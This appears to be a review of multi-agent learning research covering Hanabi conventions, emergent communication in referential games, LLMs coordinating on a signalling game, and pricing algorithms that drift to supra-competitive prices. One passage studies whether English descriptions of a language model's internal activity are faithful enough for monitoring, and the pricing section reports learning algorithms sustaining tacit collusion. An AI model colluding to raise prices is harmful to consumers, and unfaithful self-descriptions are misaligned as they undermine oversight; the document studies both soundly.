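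Other-Play leaves some conventions in place even with all 120 colour permutations. For example, agents could learn that any colour hint means "play the newest card it points to". This rule treats all colours alike, so shuffling them doesn't change it. A separate training run could settle on the oldest card instead, and agents from the two runs would misread each other's hints.

### Reading past actions literally

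Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, while assuming that both players will from now on follow the policy being learned. A belief model fills in the hidden cards consistently with $\pi_0$, and the learner estimates how well play would go from there.

At level 1, $\pi_0$ chooses among the legal actions at random. A random player's hint conveys almost nothing beyond its literal content, so the agent has no reason to look for more. A small game from the same work shows the effect. In the version in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he guesses correctly, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess. Alice can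 end the game and gain the team 1 point, switch a light on or off as a signal without affecting the score, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal.

A pair that trains together can agree that turning the light "on" means cat and earn 10 points. If half of all pairs choose the opposite code, randomly matched players average 0. A level-1 Bob assumes that Alice set the light at random, so he still thinks a cat and a dog are equally likely. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, so he declines to guess. For Alice, signalling is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth $10 - 5 = 5$. She removes the wall, which any other level-1 Bob would also understand.

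Hints regain some meaning at later levels. Level 2 uses the level-1 policy as its $\pi_0$, level 3 uses the level-2 policy, and so on. A level-1 agent in Hanabi has good reason to hint at cards that its partner can use, so its choice of hint is informative. A level-2 agent can learn that a card is more likely to be playable because its partner pointed it out. This convention follows from how level-1 agents play, so separate training runs can reach it in the same way.

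Fukushima and Puphal tested this by pairing agents of different levels, using all 25 combinations of the five training runs at each level. Level-5 agents averaged between 22.84 and 23.80 with partners from levels 2 to 4, close to the 24.1 of level-5 self-play. With level-1 partners they averaged 18.62, below the 21.09 that a level-1 agent scores with a copy of itself. The level-5 agents caused most of the problem. When a level-5 agent played a card straight after a colour hint from a level-1 partner, the play failed 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent in level-5 self-play, because it treated the hint as an instruction to play when its partner had not given it as one.

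### The convention gap

A drop in score shows that two agents had incompatible habits, but not which ones. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, therefore compare each play with what the player could have known from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. For $N$ plays, the convention gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

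where $\hat p_i$ is the probability of failure on literal information alone, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a player knows only that a card in their hand is blue, nobody has played a blue card yet, and no other blue cards are visible. Three of the ten blue cards are 1s, so playing the card should fail 70 per cent of the time. If such plays fail only 10 per cent of the time, the partner's choice of hint must have carried information beyond its literal content.

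| Players | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

Agents at higher levels make plays that appear riskier than those of level-1 agents, but they fail less often. At level 5, about three quarters of the gap between expected and actual failures comes from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. These plays are expected to fail 41.1 per cent of the time but fail only 0.8 per cent of the time. The agents have in effect adopted the rule that a colour hint marks a playable card.

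A positive gap does not prove that the receiver understood a convention. Fukushima and colleagues show that if the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a true gap other than zero means that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some further way. A partner who tends to hint at playable cards is enough to produce such a gap, which may be why level 1 has a small one although it learned to read hints literally. An agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe will have a gap of zero whatever its partner conveys. The gap doesn't measure skill either. The human pairs had a larger gap than level 5 but averaged 18.52 points, compared with level 5's 24.16.

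### Blocking conventions

To find out how much the agents depend on their conventions, Fukushima and Puphal blocked some of them in level-5 pairs. They sorted plays into categories by context, such as what hints had revealed about the card and how long ago. Whenever an agent was about to make a play in a blocked category, it had to take its next-best action instead. The researchers did not retrain the networks, and they used the same 1,000 shuffled decks in every condition.

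Blocking any frequent play will disrupt a team, even if the play involves no convention. The experiment included a frequency-matched control, which blocked plays at random, regardless of context, as often as the real test did. Only a drop in score beyond the control's can be attributed to losing a convention. For the category that contributed most to the gap, blocking lowered the score by 0.39 points, while random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. The 0.12-point difference could be due to chance.

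Blocking the top eight categories one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. Both figures include the general disruption caused by blocking. The control suggests that random blocking would lower the score by about 0.84 points in the first case, slightly more than the actual drop, and by about 1.03 in the second. Disruption would then explain only about 0.19 of the 1.07-point difference. This estimate is uncertain because the joint block stopped plays more often than any of the random controls did, so the researchers had to extrapolate.

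Fukushima and Puphal attribute this to the agents having several ways to use the same information. When they blocked every immediate response to a colour hint, many of the same plays reappeared a turn later, and the score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. When they banned agents from ever playing a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points. A designer who removes one convention and sees little change therefore can't conclude that it was unimportant, since another may have replaced it. The losses might shrink if the agents could retrain under the restrictions.

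### What human players share

The human games came from hanab.live, an online platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. In one of these, the finesse, a player gives a hint about one card to tell their partner to play a different card from an agreed position. In 193 human plays that fit this pattern, the chance of failure based on literal information alone was 69.6 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent failed. Level-5 agents rarely make such plays and gain little from them when they do. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce this convention, because its agents interpret each hint using a fixed earlier policy that never used hints that way.

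People who had hardly played together in the recorded games still had a gap of 22.1 points. Other-Play and level-1 agents are also meant to coordinate with near-strangers, but these people did it by using a system of conventions they already shared. A newcomer can look up those conventions, unlike the ones a self-play pair develops.

In some games between people and AI agents, one side lacks the habits the other expects. Fukushima and colleagues examined 2,040 games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints to prompt a particular response. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without accounting for how its partner will interpret them.

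| AI partner | Expected failures of human plays | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |

The players took similar risks with all three partners, but their plays failed about twice as often with Outer. The difference also appeared among people who had played with more than one agent. An agent that uses hints only for their literal content may therefore be a poor partner for a person who expects hints to imply more, though nobody in this study played with a level-1 agent.

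The case for removing conventions is strongest when partners have no common background. Level-1 agents fail about as often with separately trained level-1 partners (6.5 per cent) as with themselves (6.3 per cent), but they score about 3 points lower than level-5 agents do in self-play. In preliminary tests, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents, which are trained to avoid arbitrary codes, scored higher with human players than self-play agents did.

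But strong human players rely on conventions, which is evidence against removing all of them. In a second set of human games, where the average score was 23.45, the gap was 27.62 points. The collection left out games that ended in three failures, which by itself raises both figures. These results don't show that conventions made the players strong, and the players may not be typical because they had learned a published system. The results still suggest that designers should remove conventions that a new partner can't know, and keep or teach those that the partner is likely to share.

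### Finding out which conventions a partner knows

An agent could also learn many conventions and work out which one to use. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue in *ConventionPlay* that an agent working with people can't realistically avoid conventions, because people often settle on habits shaped by their own history. An earlier version of the paper defines a convention as a set of policies in which each policy scores nearly as well with the others as with a copy of itself, but clearly worse with policies from other sets.

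The method first trains many agents in self-play and uses their cross-play scores to group them by convention. It then trains adaptive partners, each of which can follow some of the conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptive partners. If a partner starts with a poor convention, the agent can try a better one for a few steps, then adopt the partner's convention if the partner doesn't switch.

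Sriraman and colleagues tested this on three tasks: a repeated matching game much like the levers, one in which two agents must meet at a landmark, and a simulated manufacturing task called Task-Relay. The table gives the normalised reward for the version of the method that groups agents by clustering, when every convention had a different value.

| Task | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best other method | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best other method |
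|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 52.6 | 48.1 | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 66.1 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Task-Relay | 53.7 | 14.5 | 44.7 | 44.3 |

The paper reports a gain of 10 to 50 per cent with adaptive partners and a loss of 0 to 5 per cent with fixed ones, because the agent wastes steps trying to change a partner that can't adapt. In Task-Relay, agents trained by other methods often waited for each other to commit. The experiments did not include Hanabi, which has far more conventions and where a few failed trials can use up all the team's lives.

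### Language models and the light signal

Language models apply conventions from their training text to games they have never played. Hayler and colleagues gave several models a written description of the cat-and-dog game and told them to play well with independently developed partners. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have secured by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog. Each described its choice as the usual or natural one, although Gemini had also written that there was no inherent reason to prefer either.

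Several models, playing as Alice, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so their signal conveyed nothing. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy. More capable models were not reliably better. Extra reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of the natural signal should then have been able to earn the full 10 points. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, and turned the light on in the rest.

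The models performed better when the researchers gave them all the same short statement of general principles for coordinating with strangers. In the cat-and-dog game, they then consistently chose the safe 5 points. The statement is itself a shared convention for choosing a strategy, rather than for what a light means, and it helps only if the developers of both agents adopt it.

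## Messages about pixels instead of objects

In Hanabi, the rules give every hint a literal meaning, which agents can add to. In research on emergent communication, the symbols mean nothing at first and acquire meaning only through training. The usual test is the referential game, which descends from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees a target image and sends a symbol. A receiver sees the symbol and a set of images and has to pick the target. If it picks correctly, both agents get a reward.

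*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round, both agents saw the same two photographs, each of a different kind of object. The sender was told which was the target and chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After training, every pair of agents succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time.

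The researchers wanted to know whether the symbols had come to stand for kinds of object, which the reward doesn't require. Suppose the sender sends A when the target is the brighter photograph and B when it is the darker one. The receiver can always pick correctly, even if neither agent can tell a cat from a car. The amount of green or the number of sharp edges would also work, as long as both agents use the same property. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares such schemes to hash codes, short strings that computers calculate from data to tell items apart without describing them.

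One type of sender used only two symbols and still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Its choice of symbol must have depended on a comparison of the two photographs, because labelling the target alone couldn't produce a success rate above about 75 per cent. With two labels, a random distractor has the same label as the target at least half the time, and the receiver must then guess. The comparison may have involved objects, because the two symbols roughly separated living things from non-living ones.

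Another type of sender used up to 58 symbols. The objects came from 20 categories, such as mammals and weapons. In one set-up, when objects were grouped by the symbol the sender used for them, 41 per cent belonged to their group's most common category, compared with about 18 per cent by chance. Lazaridou and colleagues then showed the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of object, so that the agents no longer shared the details of an image. The figure rose to 45 per cent, but the level expected by chance also rose, to 24 per cent.

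### Comparing the agents' internal representations

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained 100 pairs of agents on each version of the game and examined how their networks represented the photographs. An existing vision network first turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers that reflects fairly well what kind of object the photograph shows. Each agent then converted this list into its own representation.

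The researchers compared patterns of similarity because the numbers in two networks can't be compared one by one. For each network, they calculated how similar its representations were for every pair of images. They then measured the rank correlation between the two networks' lists of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the pairs of images have the same order in both networks, from most to least alike.

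| Representations compared | Same photographs, successful pairs | Same photographs, failed pairs | Different photographs, successful pairs | Different photographs, failed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Sender and input | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Receiver and input | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Successful agents agreed almost perfectly with each other but only weakly with the input. When both agents saw the same photographs, successful pairs had also moved further from the input than failed pairs, although only four pairs failed. When the agents saw different photographs, 81 pairs failed, and they were about as far from the input as the successful pairs.

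With this drift, photographs of the same kind of object became less similar in the agents' representations. The drift might have been harmless if they had become more similar, since the agents never had to tell one dog from another and could have come to represent all dogs alike. On a scale where 0 is the average similarity for all pairs of images and 1 is one standard deviation above it, same-kind pairs scored 1.94 in the input but 0.57 in the sender trained on identical photographs. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

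Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with noise (random numbers drawn from a normal distribution). Agents trained on identical photographs picked the right noise input 95 per cent of the time, and agents trained on different photographs 87 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The second group scored 98 per cent when both agents saw the same photographs, which is a fairer comparison than the 83 per cent it scored in its own game. When the researchers made the other noise input the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases, which again suggests that the agents were comparing the two inputs.

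Noise contains no objects, so the agents must have been communicating about something else. The similarity scores are better evidence that they also ignored the objects in photographs, which the result with noise doesn't prove. Lazaridou and colleagues found a link between symbols and categories, but a low-level code could also produce one, since kinds of object differ in colour and texture. Bouchacourt and Baroni did not identify the features that the agents used, but they can't literally have been pixels, because the agents received the vision network's output.

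### Training on differently altered copies

If the problem is that both agents see the same low-level detail, one remedy is to make that detail differ between them. Showing them different photographs of the same kind of object does this, but somebody has to label every photograph first. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, avoided the need for labels by giving the agents copies of the same photograph and randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring each copy separately. If the sender's copy is darker than the receiver's, a symbol for a particular brightness no longer helps the receiver, but a dog in the photograph is usually still recognisable in both copies.

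The agents trained from scratch on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The sender saw only the target and chose one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 images. Guessing would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time. In some pairs the two agents shared a vision network, and in others each agent had its own. The last column of the table gives the mutual information between symbols and object categories, scaled from 0 to 1.

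| Copies in training | Vision networks | Success on photographs | Success on noise | Link between symbols and categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | Not above chance |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

Agents trained on altered copies did no better than chance on noise, and their success on photographs was about ten points lower. Choosing agents by their success on photographs would therefore have favoured the pair trained on identical copies, even though that pair's symbols had no detectable connection with objects. Agents trained on identical copies also did better on 80 unfamiliar categories, scoring 91 to 93 per cent compared with 72 to 74 per cent for the others, presumably because a code based on low-level detail works equally well for any object.

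Dessì and colleagues point out that failing on noise isn't enough to show that symbols refer to objects, so they also compared the symbols with the category labels. Some symbols from the altered-copy training had recognisable meanings, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors, while another covered things that glow in the dark. Altering the copies discourages only codes based on features that the alterations disturb, and a bright patch on a dark background survives cropping and blurring quite well.

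Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, tried to correct the representations directly. With a newer vision network, they again found that agents' representations drifted from the input and that agents could communicate about noise. They then added a training penalty for differences between the agents' patterns of similarity, or between those patterns and the input's. This stopped the drift, but the agents still did better than chance on noise. They also got no better at distinguishing difficult pairs, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Agents evidently don't have to use the input's structure in their messages even when the network preserves it.

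### Why success does not reveal meaning

A short calculation shows how little the success rate depends on what the symbols mean. Suppose the sender sees only the target, there is one random distractor, and a share $p_m$ of all images gets symbol $m$. The receiver has to guess only when both images have the same symbol, so its best possible success rate is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m p_m^2 .$$

The formula depends on how many images share a symbol but not on which ones. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for any number of randomly drawn distractors. If a sender uses all its messages equally often, some receiver can achieve the best possible score with it, even if the sender assigned the messages to images at random. The proof assumes that the receiver can learn any mapping.

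For $K$ equally common symbols and $n$ candidate images, the best success rate is $\frac{K}{n}\left[1 - (1 - 1/K)^n\right]$. In the game with 128 images, this rate is 94 per cent if the sender always names the correct one of 1,000 equally common categories, and 97 per cent if it uses all 2,048 symbols equally in an arbitrary code. The pair whose symbols had no detectable link with categories scored 92.8 per cent, about what a pair would score if its sender named objects almost perfectly.

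Ben Zion and colleagues show that a reconstruction game constrains the meaning of messages more than a game of picking the target does. In the reconstruction game, the receiver has to produce the image itself and loses reward in proportion to the squared distance from the original. Its best response to a message is the average of all images that share that message, so the sender does best to give similar images the same message. In experiments with pictures of simple shapes, images that shared a message varied 48 per cent less than they would under random assignment, compared with 18 per cent less in the target-picking game. But similarity here means numerical closeness between inputs, so if the inputs are raw pixels, two photographs of the same dog in different light may count as very different.

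### Messages that change nothing

Success in a referential game at least shows that the receiver uses the symbol, because it has no other information about which image is the target. In other environments, a message can carry information that no agent acts on. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change the receiver's behaviour.

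Lowe and colleagues trained two agents on games in which each agent sends a message and then chooses an action. Both agents could see the table of rewards, which changed at random every round. The messages appeared meaningful, since they helped predict what their sender would do next. In games with two actions per agent, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action was 0.202. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The mutual information was still 0.198, although the original messages could no longer affect the other agent.

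The correlation arose because the same layers of the network fed both the choice of action and the choice of message. Training for good actions made these layers sort situations by the best action, and the messages reflected that sorting whether or not they were useful. With separate networks for messages and actions, the value fell to 0.028. The receivers had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the table of rewards.

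Lowe and colleagues measured listening by varying the message in a fixed situation and checking whether the receiver's action probabilities changed. The probabilities hardly changed in 89 per cent of the two-action games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-action games. The situation has to stay fixed because a receiver may respond to the same message by going left in half of all games and right in the other half, so its actions would seem unrelated to the message when averaged over games. Cutting off the messages is a less reliable test, since a network can do badly on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful.

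### Recent tests of what messages mean

Researchers can investigate what messages mean by comparing them with a list of candidate meanings. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) did this for 25 training runs of a task in which agents guide a vehicle to a goal. The messages carried roughly equal amounts of information about the goal's location and the required steering direction, so no single word would translate them. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) grouped photographs by the message they produced and found that one broad category dominated the group for a relatively high share of messages. The paper interprets this as evidence that the messages capture concepts, but messages about a colour or texture typical of the category could produce the same pattern.

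Agreement between agents is not sufficient evidence either. In a control experiment in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026), agents accepted every message their partner proposed. They agreed closely but used only about 3.5 different messages on average, compared with 91 when they could reject proposals that didn't fit what they saw.

Agents can also succeed every time while interpreting the same signal differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees which state the environment is in, and the receiver must choose the action that fits it. Neither sees what the other sees or does. For example, agent 1 may use "ba" for the first state while agent 2 uses it for the second. If each has learned the right response to the other's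 signals, they never fail.

A newcomer that receives "ba" from both agents can't respond correctly to both, because its response depends only on the signal. In the experiments, agents with mismatched interpretations failed to coordinate with new partners. Mismatches did not persist in groups of three or more agents that all interacted with each other from the start.

Even messages in plain English can be broadly right but wrong in detail. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a system in which one network describes a language model's internal activity in English and another reconstructs the activity from that description. Denamganaï used the second network to rank descriptions by how well they fitted the activity. It ranked the correct description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but above a description with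 a single false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance in a sample of 35.

A more likely reason than a private code is that training rewarded descriptions that led to roughly the right reconstruction and never required them to rule out a close alternative. The descriptions don't seem to rely on a private code, because the reconstruction hardly changed when an unrelated model reworded them without changing their meaning. The test covered one trained system, and Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were correct.

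## Pricing algorithms that misread the effect of their own prices

An agent's learning can go wrong because of another agent that it neither observes nor communicates with. This can happen when online sellers use programs that try different prices and keep the most profitable one. A seller's profit also depends on its rivals' prices, but many of these programs don't account for them. Such a program can attribute profit to its own high price when it earned that profit only because a rival's price was also high at the time.

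Suppose two sellers each choose between a low and a high price every hour, and a seller's profit is as follows.

| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges low | 4 | 8 |
| Seller charges high | 1 | 6 |

Each seller earns more by charging a low price, whatever its rival does. But both earn more when both charge high prices than when both charge low ones, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

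Now suppose a program records only its own price and profit, and the rival charges the same price in a share $q$ of the program's trials. The average profits it records are

$$\text{high: } 6q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 5q, \qquad \text{low: } 4q + 8(1-q) = 8 - 4q.$$

If the sellers pick prices by independent coin flips, $q$ is one half and the averages are 3.5 for the high price and 6 for the low price, so the low price correctly looks better. At $q = 0.9$, the averages are 5.5 for high and 4.4 for low. The high price looks better once $q$ exceeds 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

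The averages are accurate, but each one combines the effect of the seller's own price with the effect of the rival's. The program attributes the combined effect to the seller's price alone. In statistics, this credit assignment error is called omitted-variable bias.

### Experiments that coincide

The sellers' trials can coincide even if their programs never communicate. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two sellers that each use a standard method called the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. In period $t$, it charges the price $k$ with the highest index

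$$I_k = \bar\pi_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_k}},$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is the average profit at that price so far and $n_k$ is the number of times the seller has charged it. The second term is a bonus for prices that the seller has rarely tried. A lone seller facing stable demand is guaranteed to find its best price this way.

Hansen and colleagues proved that if there are only two prices and demand has no random variation, two such sellers always charge the same price from the third period on, and the share of periods in which they charge the low price shrinks to zero.

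This happens because identical programs with identical records make identical choices. With the profits above, suppose both sellers start with high and then try low, so each records 6 for high and 4 for low. Both charge high until the bonus for the neglected low price exceeds the difference of 2, which happens in period 25. Both then try low, earn 4 and go back to high. They repeat the test in about periods 160 and 870, again together, so neither ever earns the 8 that a seller gets by charging low alone. If their first trials don't match, each records 1 for high and 8 for low. Their records are still identical, so their later trials coincide and the averages drift towards 6 and 4.

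Random variation in demand can break this pattern, because the sellers' records then differ and they test the low price at different times. Hansen and colleagues simulated sellers with 91 possible prices, from $0.10 to $1.00. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) was $0.40, and the monopoly price, which maximised the sellers' joint profit, was $0.80. With the noisiest demand, the median price after two million periods was $0.47, and the two sellers' prices ended up within a cent of each other in 3 per cent of runs. With the least noisy demand, the median price was $0.75, and the share of such runs was 69 per cent.

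Demand in these simulations was $0.48 - 0.9p + 0.6p'$, where $p$ is the seller's price and $p'$ the rival's. If the two prices always move together, the seller observes demand of $0.48 - 0.3p$. Buyers then seem only a third as sensitive to the seller's price as they really are, and the most profitable price appears to be $0.80, which is the monopoly price. But if the rival stayed at $0.80, the seller would earn a third more by cutting its price to about $0.53 than it would at $0.80.

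Independent random experiments prevented the mistake in these simulations. When each program charged a random price 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise the price with the best average, prices stayed close to $0.41 at nearly every noise level. A later paper, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), finds that prices can become correlated even if the sellers experiment independently at the start. It contrasts this with two other 2026 papers, in which sellers who kept making independent random price changes converged on the competitive price unless something linked them, such as one seller imitating the other.

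### How two learners become coupled

However, continued random experiments are not always enough. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies Q-learning agents with no memory of past play. Each agent keeps one value estimate per action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks at random. It updates only the estimate for the action it took.

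In the pricing example, such sellers go through a cycle. While both usually charge the high price, they occasionally try the low one and earn 8, so their estimates for low gradually rise. Eventually one seller switches to low. The other's profit from high drops to 1, and it soon switches too. Both then earn 4, and their estimates for low fall quickly because they charge low nearly all the time. They rarely update their estimates for high, which still largely reflect the profit of 6 from when both charged it. High soon looks better again, and the two return to it at almost the same time. Neither charges high against a low-priced rival for long enough to learn how little that earns. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

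To analyse the cycle, they approximated learning by differential equations. If each update becomes smaller while updates become more frequent, the randomness averages out and the estimates follow a smooth path given by the average update. Let $H$ and $L$ be the estimates for high and low in the pricing example, and assume that both sellers have the same estimates and care only about current profit. While both favour high, the equations are

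$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)\Big[6\Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big) + 1 \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{2} - H\Big],$$

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big[8\Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big) + 4 \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{2} - L\Big].$$

The factor in front of each bracket is how often the seller charges that price, and the bracket is the gap between the price's average profit and the current estimate. The learning rate does not appear because it only sets the unit of time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimates change as follows.

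| Both sellers favour | $H$ moves towards | Rate | $L$ moves towards | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.75 | 0.95 | 7.80 | 0.05 |
| Low | 1.25 | 0.05 | 4.20 | 0.95 |

The estimate for the low price has the higher target in both rows, so sellers that updated both estimates at the same rate would settle on the low price. At these unequal rates, the pair can instead stay near the point where the two estimates are equal, at about 5.73, and favour the high price about 93 per cent of the time. If the estimate for the high price starts far enough below the estimate for the low price, the pair settles on the low price.

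Banchio and Mantegazza's main example is a game in which two players each decide whether to put $2 into a pool that grows by a factor $g$ and is then shared equally. Coupling can occur whenever $\varepsilon$, the share of the time that players act at random, is below $1 - \sqrt{(2-g)/g}$. At $g = 1.8$, the players would have to act at random two thirds of the time to rule it out, whereas researchers usually set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 or less. The formula assumes that both players start with the same estimates. Without that assumption, the equations behave chaotically, but the simulated players still cooperated for a similar share of the time.

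The random experiments by Hansen and colleagues may have worked better because their programs used plain averages. In a plain average, each new result at a price counts for less the more often the seller has already charged that price. This roughly offsets the difference in how often the seller updates each price's estimate.

### Updating the prices not charged

A program can also even out its learning rates by calculating, after each period, what every other price would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* with two sellers of an identical product that costs them 2 per unit. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and pay at most 10. The sellers have 100 possible prices, and the competitive outcomes are 2.03 and 2.13. The table shows where prices settled in 100 simulations of each method.

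| Estimates updated | Lowest price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for the price charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| For all prices, using exact profits | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| For all prices, assuming only that a higher price never sells more | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

With the first method, every estimate starts above any profit the seller could make, so the programs try one price after another and their estimates fall. They stop when both happen to charge the same price and it earns more than they estimate for any other price. In one run, they charged the same price 22 times before settling on 8.89. Either seller could then have taken the whole market and almost doubled its profit by going one step lower. But its estimates for lower prices came from periods when the rival had undercut or matched it, so they were too low for the program to try those prices again.

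Exact updating removes this error. In the example with two prices, a seller that charged the high price against a high-priced rival would raise its estimate for the low price towards 8, even though it hadn't charged that price. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that a learner with equal learning rates finds the dominant strategy if there is one, provided the other players keep trying all their actions.

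The third method needs only the number of units sold, whereas exact updating requires the seller to know its rival's price and how demand works. For each higher price, the program calculates what the seller would earn by selling its current quantity at that price. If the program's estimate of earnings at that price is above this amount, the estimate must be too high, and the program lowers it.

### Mistake or punishment?

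Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain high prices differently. Their Q-learning sellers remember both sellers' previous prices, so they can respond to each other. After training, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment the sellers had learned. If so, the sellers aren't misreading the effect of their prices, because a price cut does lose money once the rival retaliates.

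Economists call collusion genuine when rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious when the algorithms fail to find a profitable price cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that policies with and without punishment can both produce high prices, so we can't tell which kind is present from the price level alone.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and switched off learning before testing them. By then, prices had settled on average two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. These results agree with those of Calvano and colleagues. The researchers then examined whether the rival's response was punishment.

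When the researchers forced one seller to raise its price, the rival lowered its own in 960 pairs, much as it had after a cut. The researchers accept that this is weak evidence against punishment, because a punisher may react to any departure from the agreed price. They also found that prices could return to a high level without the sellers recognising a deviation. Each seller had 15 possible prices, giving 225 combinations of previous prices, and the sellers' policies determined which combination followed which. In 914 pairs, every combination eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices, so the pair would return there after any disturbance.

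In another test, each seller faced a scripted rival that charged a high price until the seller undercut it, and the competitive price from then on. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77 per cent undercut the rival within four periods and lost the benefit of its high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best plan against each rival's fixed policy. On average, it earned 17.5 per cent more than the seller's own policy, so the rival's response deterred a simple one-period price cut but not a well-planned series of price changes. A seller would need to know its rival's entire policy to calculate that plan. The gain fell to 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study. These results are evidence against a complete punishment scheme, though the rival's reactions may still help keep prices high.

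Unlike the sellers in the earlier examples, these sellers can see their rival's last price. But they experiment less and less during training, so they stop trying more profitable alternatives.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched sellers from different training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. High prices thus depended on a convention between training partners, as many of the hints in Hanabi did. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar drop when they rematched their sellers, but those sellers were still learning and partly recovered.

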